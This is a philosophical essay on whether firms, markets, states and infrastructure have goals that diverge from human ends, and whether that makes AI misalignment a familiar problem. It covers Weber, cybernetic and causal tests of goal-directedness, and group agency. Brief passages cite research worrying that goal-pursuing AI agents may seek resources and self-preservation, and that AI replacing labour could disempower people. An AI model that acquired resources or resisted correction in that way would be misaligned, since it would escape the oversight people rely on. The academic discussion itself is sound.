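# Whether institutions and infrastructure already pursue goals at odds with human ends

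## The claim and the three theses inside it

Writers in sociology, economics and philosophy have long argued that firms, states, markets and bureaucracies pursue ends of their own, which differ from those of the people who work in them, buy from them or live under them. The argument now also appears in the debate over artificial intelligence (AI), where researchers worry about misalignment, the possibility that an AI system will pursue something other than what people want from it. Some commentators reason that if institutions already do this, misaligned AI would be a new form of an old problem.

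In everyday speech, people usually make the claim about a company or an office. A company earns a steady profit that would satisfy its founder, but its investors expect more next year and its rivals are cutting prices. So the managers expand, and people say the company has to grow. A benefits office turns a man away because his form lacks a stamp, even though he clearly qualifies, and people say the office serves its own rules.

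In *The Alignment Problem Is Not New*, the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly (2023) makes the complaint about corporations in general. He writes that people have given them one overriding command, to raise profit and shareholder value, and he blames that command for the selling of opioids, the denial of climate change and the design of addictive internet products. The complaint about offices is older. The German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920), whose account of modern administration underlies much of this literature, observed in *Bureaucracy* that an office tends to go on existing after it has fulfilled its task. Kamenka (1989), in a work also called *Bureaucracy*, describes a bureaucracy as, at its core, a staff that carries out large administrative tasks under policies dictated by rulers above it. By this definition the staff has no ends except those it receives, so it is odd that an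 office would outlast its task.

An institution, in the broad sense used here, is a lasting set of rules and roles that organises what many people do. Firms and ministries are institutions, and so are markets, although nobody runs them.

### The argument in premises

Complaints like these run several claims together. The full argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Some institutions, markets or technical systems have goals, or behave as if they had (the goal thesis).
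2. What these systems pursue or produce departs from what people want or need (the divergence thesis).
3. An AI system is misaligned when what it pursues or produces departs from what people want or need.
4. Misaligned AI and misaligned institutions do not differ in any way that matters to the danger or to the remedy.
5. So AI misalignment is a known kind of problem rather than a new one (the familiarity thesis).

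Line 3 is only a definition. The argument depends mostly on line 4, which is easy to leave unstated. O'Reilly relies on it when he proposes that governments register and audit AI models much as they register companies and make them disclose their finances. But two systems can both serve people badly and still differ in how fast they act, how well anyone can inspect them, and whether they would keep running if people stopped turning up for work.

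Someone can hold any of the three theses without the others. For example, outcomes can diverge from human ends without any goal behind the divergence. Suppose the harvest fails in a poor district, and merchants ship what grain there is to a richer town because buyers there pay more. Each merchant is just trying to sell at a good price. The district can go short of food without anyone aiming at hunger and without the market having any aim.

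Heystee (2023), in *Jacques Ellul, AI, and the Autonomy of Technique*, makes a similar claim about technology. Heystee calls something "out-of-control" when it behaves counter to human interests or purposes and there is no obvious prospect of anyone bringing it back under them. On this view, modern society already fits that description because people organise it for maximum efficiency instead of for any human end, so those who fear a future rogue AI are worrying too late. Yet Heystee also denies that technique (the French thinker Jacques Ellul's word for the totality of rationally worked-out methods) exists as a separate thing with a will. It exists only where people practise it and machines carry it out. Heystee therefore accepts the divergence and familiarity theses without positing an agent that has the goal. One could answer that "maximum efficiency" is effectively a goal, which seems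 fair under the looser wording of the goal thesis, "behave as if they had".

The goal thesis can also be true and harmless. A lifeboat society has a goal as clearly as any organisation does, and the people it rescues share that goal.

Even if institutions have goals that diverge from human ends, it doesn't follow that AI poses a familiar problem. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) accepts that economies and states already reward some outcomes that are bad for people, but argues that AI would bring something new. Until now, it argues, every economy and state has needed human labour and thought to function, which has limited how far any of them could drift from human interests. Even regimes that committed atrocities tended to collapse eventually if they failed to meet basic human needs. AI that replaced human workers would remove that limit. The paper discusses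 incentives more than goals, but someone who believes that states have goals could use the same argument.

The familiarity thesis doesn't settle how worried anyone should be, either. O'Reilly finds it useful because corporate governance offers failures to learn from and tools to borrow. Heystee takes it to mean that what people dread has already happened.

### Alignment, proxies and the principal-agent problem

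Kulveit and colleagues define alignment as the degree to which a system satisfies what humans want, individually or collectively. They apply this definition to both AI systems and societal systems, and say they are not judging whether a system is ethical or just. By this standard, they call present societies "fairly aligned". They give the example of a consumer in a rich country, who can reliably buy a cup of coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas, most working for their own reasons, keep up a long chain of production.

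Managers can seldom observe how well they are serving people, so they rely on a proxy, a measurable stand-in for an end that is hard to measure. A police chief cannot count safety, for example, so they count reported crimes instead. That number may fall because the streets are safer or because victims have given up reporting them.

Economists call another source of divergence the principal-agent problem. It arises when one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, to act for it, and the agent both knows more about the work and wants something different. For example, a shareholder cannot follow a chief executive's daily decisions, and the chief executive may prefer a larger firm to a more profitable one. The problem requires both the gap in knowledge and the difference in aims. A principal who could see everything could correct the agent, and the agent's extra knowledge would help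 if they both wanted the same thing. Because the principal and the agent are both people, the problem can explain much institutional misbehaviour without assuming that the firm itself wants anything.

Companies often pay executives partly in stock options, to bring their interests closer to those of shareholders. O'Reilly objects that this gives the people who are supposed to govern the corporate machine the same reward as the machine itself. Executives and directors are among the few people who can restrain a company on the public's behalf, and options give them a financial reason not to. If he is right, bringing managers' interests closer to the owners' can move the firm further from the interests of everyone else. So it is risky to speak of "aligning" an institution without saying with whom.

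### Whose ends count as human ends

"Human ends" is the least precise phrase in the argument. It can mean the goals of an institution's owners, its members, or everyone it affects, or it can mean what is good for people whether or not they want it.

According to O'Reilly, Purdue Pharma, the American maker of the opioid painkiller OxyContin, successfully lobbied regulators to limit the risk warnings planned for doctors, marketed the drug as non-addictive, and was penalized only after most of the damage was done. The firm was well aligned with its owners' financial ends while the drug sold, and badly aligned with them once the penalties arrived. Its alignment with its employees' ends was probably mixed. A sales representative wanted a salary and may also have wanted to help people in pain, and the job could provide the salary while harming those people.

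The patients are a harder case. They wanted relief, and some got it, but they did not want an addiction, and they could not weigh a risk that the marketing hid from them. Whether the firm is misaligned with them therefore depends on whether one counts the wants they acted on or the wants they would have had if they had known the facts. If the test is instead what is good for people, their wants do not matter. An addicted patient may want the next pill more than anything else and be worse off for getting it. On that test, the firm is misaligned even when it gives that patient exactly what he asks for.

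Some of the disagreement in this literature is therefore shallower than it looks. O'Reilly measures corporations against human flourishing, while Kulveit and colleagues measure societies against what people want and set justice aside. They could agree on all the facts about Purdue, and O'Reilly could still treat corporations as badly misaligned while Kulveit and colleagues call the economy reasonably aligned.

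Heystee tries to avoid the choice by saying that technological society does not pursue human ends, "whatever those ends may be". This makes the claim bolder and easier to attack. A shareholder who wants returns has a human end, and so does a patient who wants a short wait at an efficient hospital. Heystee has to explain why such people, who get something they want from the pursuit of efficiency, don't count against the claim.

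### Weber's two rationalities

Weber gave later writers terms for describing arrangements that work well by one measure and badly by another. The introduction to *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, an English edition of part of his *Economy and Society*, distinguishes formal from substantive rationality. Formal rationality is the extent to which people in an economy can calculate accurately and act on the results. Substantive rationality is how adequately the economy provides for a population, judged by a given set of values.

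The clearest case of formal rationality is capital accounting. An accountant values everything a business owns at the start of a period and again at the end, and the difference is the profit or loss. Owners can judge a tannery, a shipping line or a newspaper by that one figure. Law and administration can also be formally rational, as the benefits office was when it required its stamp. As Jon Elster explains in his chapter of Turner's *The Cambridge Companion to Weber* (2000), a formally rational court considers only the unambiguous, general features of a case, and a formally rational bureaucracy runs on general rules, hierarchy and trained full-time officials.

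No figure measures substantive rationality, and Weber did not reserve the term for humane values. The standard can be social equality, but it can also be class hierarchy or a state's military power. An economy that starves civilians to equip an army may be substantively rational by a general's standards. Like "human ends", the term does not specify whose values apply.

Weber thought the two rationalities were bound to conflict, and the introduction to the English edition gives his reasons. Accurate calculation needs real prices, which come from competition between independent businesses. The result reflects the competitors' strength, and nobody can guarantee that it meets a standard of adequate provision. Capital accounting also works best when no outside interest interferes with the market and the workforce keeps a steady discipline, conditions that may offend people's moral sentiments.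 Producers respond to effective demand, meaning wants backed by money, so a need without purchasing power never enters the accounts, as happened with the grain.

Readers of Weber disagree about what formal rationality is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Max Weber* (2007) equates it with *Zweckrationalität*, his term for a person's choice of suitable means to an end. Elster warns against equating the two. He reads formal rationality as a property of institutions, which in law and administration consists mainly of applying general rules to individual cases. It may well serve the economically powerful, as Weber maintained, but it does not follow that they set it up for that purpose, and Elster holds that nobody consciously chooses it as a means. Officials need not share an institution's purposes either, since they may do what it requires out of duty or to advance their careers.

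Elster's reading looks better, since a court can apply its rules to the letter without anyone asking what the rules achieve. It also bears on the goal thesis, because means-end reasoning has to belong to someone with an end, whereas an order made of rules and calculations can produce regular results that no one intended. Weber wrote, in a passage Elster quotes, that for sociology there is no "collective personality" that acts. So although Weber's work supplies much of the case for divergence, he rejected the goal thesis, at least in its literal form.

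He nonetheless described an order that nobody can leave. In the closing pages of *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism*, he wrote that the Puritans wanted to do disciplined work as a religious calling, whereas modern people have to do it. They are born into an economic system too large for any of them to alter. A manufacturer who defies its rules for long goes out of business, and a worker who cannot or will not adapt loses his job. Weber called this a *stahlhartes Gehäuse*, a casing as hard as steel, which English readers know as the "iron cage". Rivals, employers and customers under the same pressure keep each person in it, without anyone being in charge.

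Writers who borrow Weber's image tend to keep only its pessimism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Weber also saw calculability as a source of freedom, because people who can predict how institutions will behave can plan their lives and pursue ends of their own choosing, even while the same institutions reduce them to cogs in a machine. He did not claim to know the outcome. He thought that new prophets might appear, old ideals might revive, or the existing order might become rigid.

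The claim has a long history. Weber published *The Protestant Ethic* in 1904–05, and *Economy and Society* appeared after he died in 1920. Angus, writing on Weber's idea of rationalization, names Martin Heidegger, Hannah Arendt, Georg Lukács, Herbert Marcuse and Theodor Adorno among the later critics of modern society. In 1949, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned about machines that learn. Ellul's *The Technological Society* was published in French in 1954 and in English in 1964. The political scientist James C. Scott published *Seeing Like a State* in 1998. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano wrote *What Failure Looks Like* in 2019. O'Reilly and Heystee followed in 2023, and Kulveit and colleagues in 2025.

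## What it takes for a system to have a goal

Weber denied that any collective personality acts, but people ascribe goals to many things that have no personality. They say a thermostat is trying to keep a room at 20°C without supposing that it cares about the temperature. The goal thesis covers such cases because it includes systems that only behave as if they had goals. So before asking whether a firm or a market has a goal, one has to decide what would count as having one. Philosophers and engineers have proposed at least five tests, which lead to different conclusions even about the thermostat.

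### Intention and feedback

By the everyday test, a system has a goal if people made it or run it to achieve that goal. This is how people decide what a corkscrew is for. The problem with this test is that it places the goal in the maker rather than in the system. A clockmaker wants a clock to tell the time, but the clock isn't moving towards any final state as its hands go round.

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) uses the clock as an example and proposes a test for purpose that does not depend on the designer. Wiener and Bigelow had been trying to build a wartime device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device was not a success, as Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, but it led Wiener to think of purpose as closing the gap between a current state and an intended one.

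"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) defines behaviour as purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a final condition in which the object has a definite relation to another object or event. Purposeful behaviour is also "teleological" if negative feedback controls it, meaning that the object's current distance from the goal governs what it does next. The object must supply the energy for its own reaction, which excludes a marble rolling back to the bottom of a bowl. A homing torpedo qualifies because it senses its target and corrects its course when it strays.

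A system can pass this test and still miss its goal. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a light-seeking machine that overshoots when the light moves, overcorrects, and swings wider each time until it misses the light. They compare it to a patient with a diseased cerebellum who lifts a glass of water, his hand shaking more and more until he spills it.

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) calls behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", and concedes that this is vague. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), the philosopher Richard Taylor noted that the paper's definition of behaviour counts a perfectly still object as behaving if others move around it. His more damaging complaint was that it is hard to identify an inanimate thing's goal without tacitly bringing in human purposes.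 One could say that a sound-guided torpedo's goal is to reach the ship, to explode, or merely to keep its nose pointed at the noise, but people choose the ship because they know what torpedoes are for.

Rosenblueth and Wiener replied the same year. In a passage reproduced on the website Living Control Systems, they imagine a car chasing a man down a road and ask what important difference it would make to the analysis if a mechanism were steering instead of a person. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks only living things can have purposes, but it doesn't settle which of the torpedo's possible goals is the real one. The feedback test works best where someone can open the system and find the target, like the setting on a thermostat's dial.

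### Usefulness for prediction

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett held that a system has a goal if treating it as a rational agent reliably predicts its behaviour. He called this approach the intentional stance. An observer works out which beliefs and desires the system ought to have in its position, then expects it to act on them. For example, a rival who assumes that an airline wants to fill its planes can predict a sale in a slack month without knowing who works in the pricing department. In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett argued that a pattern is real if it allows a description shorter than a list of every detail, so goals are not a matter of taste.

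A system should count as having a goal only if attributing that goal to it improves on the prediction one could make without it. Otherwise the test looks too easy to pass. Dennett raised the case of a lectern, whose behaviour you can predict perfectly by supposing that it wants to stay exactly where it is. He answered that the desire adds nothing, because anyone could already predict that the lectern would stay put.

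MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned a comparison of this kind into a number. Suppose a mouse stands between two squares, with cheese on the left or the right with equal probability, and goes to the cheese 80% of the time. Their measure is

goal-directedness = E[log *p*(action)] − log(1/*n*)

where E is the average over what the mouse actually does, *n* is the number of moves open to it, and *p* is the probability that a goal-based prediction gives to the move it makes. That prediction is as random as it can be for a given level of success, so it assumes nothing about the mouse except its goal and its competence. The researcher uses whichever level of competence predicts best. Someone who supposes that the mouse wants cheese but bungles one time in five scores −0.50 on average, and someone who guesses at random scores −0.69. The difference, 0.19,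 is the mouse's goal-directedness. A mouse that never missed would score 0.69, and one that wandered at random would score zero.

The measure treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree, and the degree is always zero for an outcome the system cannot affect. Oddly, a mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, as MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge. Applying the measure to a ministry would mean listing its options and recording how often it took each one, which is much harder to do for a ministry than for a mouse.

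### Why the thing is there

In *Functions* (1973), the philosopher Larry Wright held that a thing's function depends on its past. On his account, the function of X is Z when X is there because it does Z, and Z is a result of X's being there. Pumping blood and making a thumping sound are both results of having a heart, but animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, so only the pumping is a function. The test covers both things people choose and things natural selection favours, so a thing can have a function without a designer.

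The philosopher Christopher Boorse replied to Wright in 1976 with the example of a leaking hose. A scientist notices chlorine escaping through a break in the hose, but the gas knocks him out before he can mend it. The break is still there because it releases gas, and the release is a result of the break. By Wright's definition, then, releasing gas is the function of the break, which seems absurd.

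The broken hose poses a problem for anyone who studies institutions, because organisations have similar faults. A ministry's reporting rules may take up so much staff time that nobody has any left to reform them. The rules then persist because of an effect that nobody wanted and that benefits nobody. Elster's main complaint about functional explanation (explaining why something exists by the effects it has) is that writers often give no evidence that an institution persists because of the effect they cite. Having a function is also not enough for having a goal, since a doorstop has a function but doesn't pursue anything.

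### What the system would do if its actions had different results

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a causal test. It defines an agent as a system that would adopt a different policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is perfectly suited to stopping the water, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. A firm would probably set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The paper uses the rock to criticize an earlier formal version of Dennett's test, which might count the rock as an agent because it is based only on what a system actually does.

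Their method also separates ends from means. For example, a mouse on ice chooses to go left or right, slips the wrong way a quarter of the time, and will find the cheese on the right nine times in ten. An experimenter changes one of these numbers, gives the mouse time to learn of the change, and checks whether it chooses differently. If the cheese is now usually on the left, the mouse goes left. If the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way, it chooses the direction away from the cheese. Then the experimenter makes the chance of getting the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up. The mouse stops adjusting to the ice, because it cared about its position only as a way to get the cheese. In principle, the same experiment would distinguish a firm that grows to increase its profit from one that grows for growth's sake, by making profit independent of size and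 checking whether the firm still expanded.

Whether a system counts as an agent depends heavily on what the modeller includes. If someone rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, the existing thermostat would still turn it on when the room got cold, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. Similarly, an analyst who left profit out of a model of a firm might conclude that the firm valued sales for their own sake.

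A further difficulty with institutions is that a firm or a ministry may adapt simply because the people in it do. The method does not reliably identify how many agents are present. In one example from Kenton and colleagues, a person and a robot share an objective, and the method wrongly assigns all their decisions to a single agent. Managers whose bonuses all depend on the same profit figure might look like one agent for the same reason. MacDermott and colleagues add that the method gives only a yes or a no, and that the researcher has to label by hand which variables are the rules that govern the others.

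### Beer's maxim

Stafford Beer, a British management consultant, offered an apparent short cut: the purpose of a system is what it does. Beer worked in cybernetics, the study of control in machines, organisms and organisations, which grew partly out of the 1943 paper. In *The Heart of Enterprise* (1979), he describes waiting for a garage to get parts for his car. The manufacturer may have been trying to tie up as little money as possible in spare parts, but as far as Beer could see, it was running a system for not supplying them. He admitted that such examples could be absurd, and concluded that the observer imputes the purpose. Quality Digest quotes his advice that "a good observer will impute the purpose of the system from its actions". In an address published as *What is cybernetics?* (2002), he called the maxim a better starting point than assumptions about anyone's good intentions.

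Beer's version is advice to observers, and a motorist and a manufacturer who both follow it can reach different conclusions about the same system's purpose. Later writers often turn it into a claim about what the system's designers intended. Dash (2024), for example, advises readers in *Systems* to start by assuming that an institution's outputs are precisely what it was designed to produce.

In April 2025 the blogger Scott Alexander attacked the maxim on Astral Codex Ten. If it were true, he argued, the purpose of a cancer hospital would be to cure two-thirds of its patients, and the purpose of the New York bus system would be to emit four billion pounds of carbon dioxide. But the hospital is trying to cure as many patients as it can, and cancer is hard to cure. The buses are there to carry people, and their exhaust is a side effect. So the maxim is wrong about failures and side effects.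 The overshooting machine of 1943, which comes from Beer's own field, supports Alexander because it has a goal and misses it.

Beer also thought it pointless to claim that a system's purpose is something it constantly fails to do. Alexander answers this in a follow-up on Astral Codex Ten, *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID* ("the purpose of a system is what it does"), with the example of Iran's intelligence service, which keeps failing to stop Israel from infiltrating the country's nuclear programme. Anyone who assumes that the service is trying to stop the infiltration will expect its officers to question security staff and intercept Israeli messages, and will predict its behaviour better than someone who rejects that assumption. The service therefore passes what is in effect Dennett's test, even though it keeps failing.

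In *Come On Scott Alexander, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Sometimes What It Does*, Reddy concedes that the purpose of a hospital is not to lose patients, because even a perfectly organised one would lose some. He defends the maxim that a system's purpose is what it does in cases where an organisation's own structure produces the result, as when a civil service talks of innovation but rewards caution. Alexander thinks ordinary language can already describe this case by saying that the goal is rapid change and perverse incentives prevent it. Reddy answers that individuals have goals, while systems have purposes. An institution's founders, leaders and staff may all want different things, and the average of their goals may be one that nobody holds.

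They could agree on everything that happens in the civil service and still disagree about how to use the word "purpose". Nelhage, another blogger, thinks much of the wider dispute comes from people using the maxim in two senses. Engineers tend to mean that one should study what a system does, whatever anyone intended. In political argument, people often mean that persistent harm is evidence of hidden intent.

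Alexander agrees that if a system keeps failing at its stated purpose and people don't change it, one should consider whether it serves some other purpose. But he objects to treating that as the only explanation. He points out that house prices stay high because of residents who like a quiet suburb, environmentalists who protect open land, investors looking for somewhere to put money, and several other groups, most of whom are not trying to make housing expensive.

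I'd put what survives this way: persistent failure that nobody corrects is evidence about what a system is maintaining.

A persistent failure is strong evidence of a goal only if somebody knew of the failure and could have corrected it at a reasonable cost. A hospital that loses a third of its cancer patients keeps trying new treatments, so its losses are weak evidence of its aims. A car manufacturer that hears the same complaint about spare parts for ten years, and could afford a bigger warehouse, is probably maintaining low stocks. It doesn't follow that anyone there wants to strand motorists. A failure can also persist without serving anybody, as the chlorine hose shows.

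### A thermostat, a firm, a market and a grid

An electricity grid has to match supply to demand at every moment. When demand exceeds supply, the generators slow and the frequency falls below its standard value, which is 50 hertz in Europe and 60 in North America. Automatic controls then raise output to stop the fall and return the frequency to the standard value. The table compares the grid with the other three systems.

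| Test | Thermostat | Firm | Market | Electricity grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designer's intention | Yes: to hold a set temperature | Yes, but founders, owners and managers may intend different things | Rarely: people design some exchanges, but many markets grew up without a plan | Yes: to deliver power reliably |
| Correction by feedback | Yes | Yes, where managers check results against a target | Doubtful: prices correct shortages, but no part of the market holds a target | Yes: the controls hold the frequency |
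| Usefulness for prediction | Barely: the switching rule predicts just as well | Yes | Little, once one knows what the traders want | Barely: the control rules predict just as well |
| Selected effect | Yes: people install it because it controls the temperature | Often: it survives because it makes money | Unclear without historical evidence | Yes: people maintain it because it delivers power |
| Different action if results differed | Not alone, but yes together with its designers | Yes, if it learns of the change | The traders adapt, but it is hard to find anything else that does | Not the automatic controls alone, but yes together with the engineers |

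The firm has the strongest claim to having a goal, although a sceptic can credit its successes to the people inside it, as in the dispute about group agency. The market has the weakest claim. In the grain example, merchants would send their grain elsewhere if the richer town stopped paying more, because each merchant adapts to what he can earn. Nothing in the market adapts to whether the poor district eats. One could still say the market behaves as if it aimed to move goods to whoever will pay most, because it tends to return to that pattern after a disturbance. This is a weaker sense of "goal" than the one in which a firm seeks profit.

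### Grades of having a goal

These results make more sense if having a goal comes in grades. The lowest grade is an assigned goal, where people use a thing for some end but the thing does nothing to correct its course, like the clock. The second is a maintained outcome, which a system restores after a disturbance, as the thermostat and the grid do. The third is an adaptive goal, for which a system would find new means if its usual ones stopped working. Systems also differ within a grade. Rosenblueth and colleagues ranked purposeful behaviour by how much prediction it involves. An amoeba merely follows a source, a cat runs to where the mouse will be, and a person throwing a stone at a moving target has to predict the paths of both the target and the stone.

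The divergence thesis does not require a goal, as the grain example showed. But most people who complain about institutions mean a harm that returns after someone tries to remove it, not just a run of bad luck. A maintained outcome is enough to support that complaint. A critic of the car manufacturer can show that stocks stay low despite the complaints without settling whether the company wants anything.

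The familiarity thesis requires an adaptive goal, at least if it is to cover the AI systems that worry researchers most. Kenton and colleagues give two reasons for the worry: competent pursuit of a goal can go badly wrong in situations the designers did not anticipate, and agents with many different goals may all find it useful to acquire resources and preserve themselves. People get little practice in dealing with such a system from using a thermostat, because it does not work around anyone who turns the dial. A tobacco company that responds to a ban on television advertising by sponsoring motor races is a closer comparison.

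By the causal test, the company may be a clearer case of an agent than some AI systems. Kenton and colleagues say that a program trained by trial and error generally stops adapting once training ends, so they count the program and its training process together as the agent. A program that could learn of a change while in use and revise its plans in response would pass the test by itself.

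## Whether firms and states are agents, or only people have goals

When a tobacco company turns to motor racing after an advertising ban, a marketing director has proposed the move, perhaps with a bonus in mind, and a board has agreed. The company seems to be adapting in pursuit of a goal, but once everything those people wanted and did has been described, it isn't obvious that the company has any further goal of its own.

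The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that companies, churches and states can be agents over and above the people who compose them. Their opponents, who include economists as well as philosophers, think that "the company wants" is shorthand for facts about people.

### How a group can hold a view that none of its members holds

*Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) defines an agent as something that has beliefs about how things are, goals for how it would like them to be, and a capacity to act on those beliefs in pursuit of those goals. Someone who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants tea, and goes to get some meets all three conditions. The definition does not require consciousness.

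Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, adds that an agent must be reasonably consistent. If it believes one thing and learns that this implies another, it must usually accept the second or give up the first. Otherwise nobody could predict its actions from its beliefs.

The simplest way to credit a group with beliefs is to attribute to it whatever all or most of its members believe. The philosopher Anthony Quinton took this view in the 1970s. For him, to say that the industrial working class is determined to resist anti-union laws is just to say that all or most industrial workers are. Pettit objects that beliefs attributed this way can be inconsistent with one another, even when each member's own beliefs are consistent.

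He imagines a company whose employees own it and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. They agree that they should do so if the danger is serious, the protection would work, and the members could bear the loss of pay. Three of them vote like this:

| | Serious danger? | Effective protection? | Bearable loss? | Give up the pay rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
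| A | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| B | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each of the three workers reasons correctly, and each rejects the plan because they think one of its three conditions fails. But they disagree about which one, so every condition passes by two votes to one while the plan loses unanimously. If they vote on the plan itself, they keep the pay rise, but the company is on record as accepting three claims and rejecting what follows from them. If the chair instead has them vote on each condition and adopts the conclusion that follows, the company buys the equipment even though every member thinks that is a mistake.

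Many groups never agree on a list of conditions, but Pettit argues that they still meet the problem over time. For example, a political party votes in March not to raise taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it votes on whether to spend more on everything else. One member wants to pay for defence by cutting other programmes, another wants to cut defence to pay for the other programmes, and a third would raise taxes and spend more on both. Each member's budget is coherent, but by majority vote the party commits to spending more on everything without raising taxes.

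Pettit says a party that did this regularly would become a laughing stock, and nobody could rely on it to pursue its purpose. It could reopen the March decision, but a group that always escaped its commitments by revising them would be no more credible. If it required unanimity, it couldn't decide many pressing questions. So Pettit expects any group with a purpose to let its past judgments bind it fairly often, even when most members would now vote the other way.

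List and Pettit generalized the problem in a 2002 theorem. Suppose a group votes on at least two claims and on whether both are true. No voting rule can guarantee the group a complete and consistent set of views if the rule must accept any consistent set of views from its members, treat the members equally, and settle every question by the same method, based only on members' views on that question. Voting on the conditions avoids the contradiction because it treats the final question differently from the others.

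So knowing what members think of a plan may not be enough to predict what their group will do. If all three workers had rejected every condition, they would still have voted unanimously against the plan, but the company would have rejected it too. Predicting the company's decision requires knowing what the workers think of each condition and which procedure they accept. Pettit insists that this isn't mysterious, because anyone who copied all the members' judgments and their willingness to follow the procedure would also copy the group's judgments.

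### What the vote proves

The example refutes Quinton by proving that a group can hold, and act on, a position that no member holds. It doesn't show that the position is bad for anybody. Here the company buys protection against electrocution, and if A is wrong about whether it works, the vote may save A's life.

It also does not show that the position will last. The workers can meet again the next day and drop the procedure. The unanimous version of the result is also fragile, because every condition passes by a single vote. If any worker changed one Yes to No, that condition would fail and the company would reject the plan, as all the workers do. If a worker changed his only No to Yes, he would support the plan, so one worker would share the company's position.

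People usually talk before they vote, so such changes are likely. Alexander and Morley (2021), in *Accounting for groups*, study deliberation within groups and challenge List and Pettit's claim that irreducible group agency is widespread. They also deny that the axioms behind the argument naturally describe how groups form judgments. Their objection seems fair for a committee of three colleagues who talk often, but it is weaker where the people who decide each condition seldom meet. In a large company, engineers may judge the danger, a supplier's test may determine whether the protection works, and the finance department may decide what the company can afford. A standing rule then triggers the purchase, and perhaps nobody considers the plan as a whole.

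A more important limit for the goal thesis is that Pettit assumes the group already has a shared purpose and explicitly declines to analyse how it got one. His argument shows that the group's judgments about how to serve that purpose can depart from its members' judgments. The workers all want to be safe and to be paid, and the company acquires no end that they lack. It does form an intention that no worker had, to give up the pay rise, but this is an intention about means. The argument therefore doesn't show that a firm can pursue growth against the wishes of everyone in it.

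### The case that only people have goals

Richard Cyert and James March began their discussion of goals in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963) by asserting that only individuals have goals. They then admitted that a theory of organizational decisions seems to need something like a goal for the organization as well, and they explained such goals as the result of bargaining. A firm is a coalition of managers, workers, investors, suppliers and others, who want different things and settle on terms that each can accept. For example, the sales manager wants full warehouses so that no customer has to wait, while the finance manager wants them nearly empty. The firm tends to address such demands one at a time, so it can have conflicting goals for years without anyone reconciling them.

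This is a considerable problem for Pettit. He thinks groups have to be consistent to be effective, whereas Cyert and March describe firms that function because they avoid confronting their inconsistencies. Pettit allows that a group may sometimes live with a contradiction, openly or covertly. If firms do so routinely, many of them are agents only on the matters where somebody has made them resolve their contradictions.

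In *Theory of the Firm* (1976), the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling described the firm as a legal fiction that serves as a nexus, or meeting point, for contracts among individuals. Employees contract to supply labour, lenders to supply money, and customers to buy. In their view, what people call the firm's behaviour is the balance these parties reach, much as a price is the balance between buyers and sellers. Jensen and Meckling thought that treating a firm as a person with intentions was as mistaken as treating the wheat market as one.

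One could object that the contracts are mostly with the company, which still owes the money on a thirty-year loan after the treasurer who signed it and everyone else on the board have retired. The loan shows that the law needs a continuing debtor, but that debtor need not be an agent, since a dead man's estate can also owe money and has no goals. Gindis and Micheler (2024), in *Institutional theory for corporate law*, make a more moderate criticism. They credit this kind of reasoning, about principals and their agents, with substantial advances in the study of company law, but find its focus too narrow.

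In *Proxy Agency*, the philosopher Kirk Ludwig (2017) explains corporate action through the roles people occupy, starting from cases where one party's act counts as another's. A corporation files for bankruptcy when its lawyers file the papers, and the United States enters into a treaty when the Senate ratifies it. In each case, people accept a rule about whose acts count as the organization's, and someone in the right position acts. On this analysis, the workers' company decides to buy the equipment because its members have agreed that the chair's announcement, after a vote of that kind, counts as the company's decision. Ludwig can therefore accept every entry in the table without supposing that the company has a mind beyond those of its members.

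Pettit replies that when the chair announces the decision, no worker intends to give up the pay rise. They form that intention afterwards, because of the decision, so the decision can't consist of it. An individualist can answer that the workers intended all along to do whatever the procedure required. That seems right, and it explains the company's decision entirely in terms of what people intend. But the individualist then has to accept that the content of the decision didn't come from anyone's view of the plan, which was Pettit's main point.

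Pettit himself gives people priority over the organizations they belong to. When a person would act one way for herself and another way as an official, he thinks she decides whether to act in her own name or the organization's. He rejects the picture of two equal agents competing for her. *Agent-Switching, Plight Inescapability, and Corporate Agency* argues that realists about corporate agency cannot easily explain how a person switches between individual and corporate agency, because nobody can stop being an individual agent. Even if Pettit can answer that objection, his view makes a company's goals depend on people remaining willing to carry them out, though they may easily remain willing if their jobs are safe and well paid.

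### Whether group goals help anyone predict

List and Pettit's best reply to the individualists appeals to prediction. Even if everything a company does depends on what its people do, no outsider could collect all the facts about thousands of employees and work out the result. But an outsider who treats the company as an agent can often predict what it will do. When a drug's patent is about to expire, for example, an analyst expects the manufacturer to look for a way to extend its protection, whoever runs the legal department. List builds on this point to argue that some organizations really are agents. He says that social scientists cannot explain what these organizations do without treating them as agents, and that people generally have reason to believe in whatever their best explanations require, as they do with gravity. He stresses that the conclusion is provisional.

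The patent case also passes Dennett's test, because the analyst's prediction depends on what she thinks the company believes. She expects one action if the company thinks it can win in court, and another, such as a merger, if it thinks it will lose.

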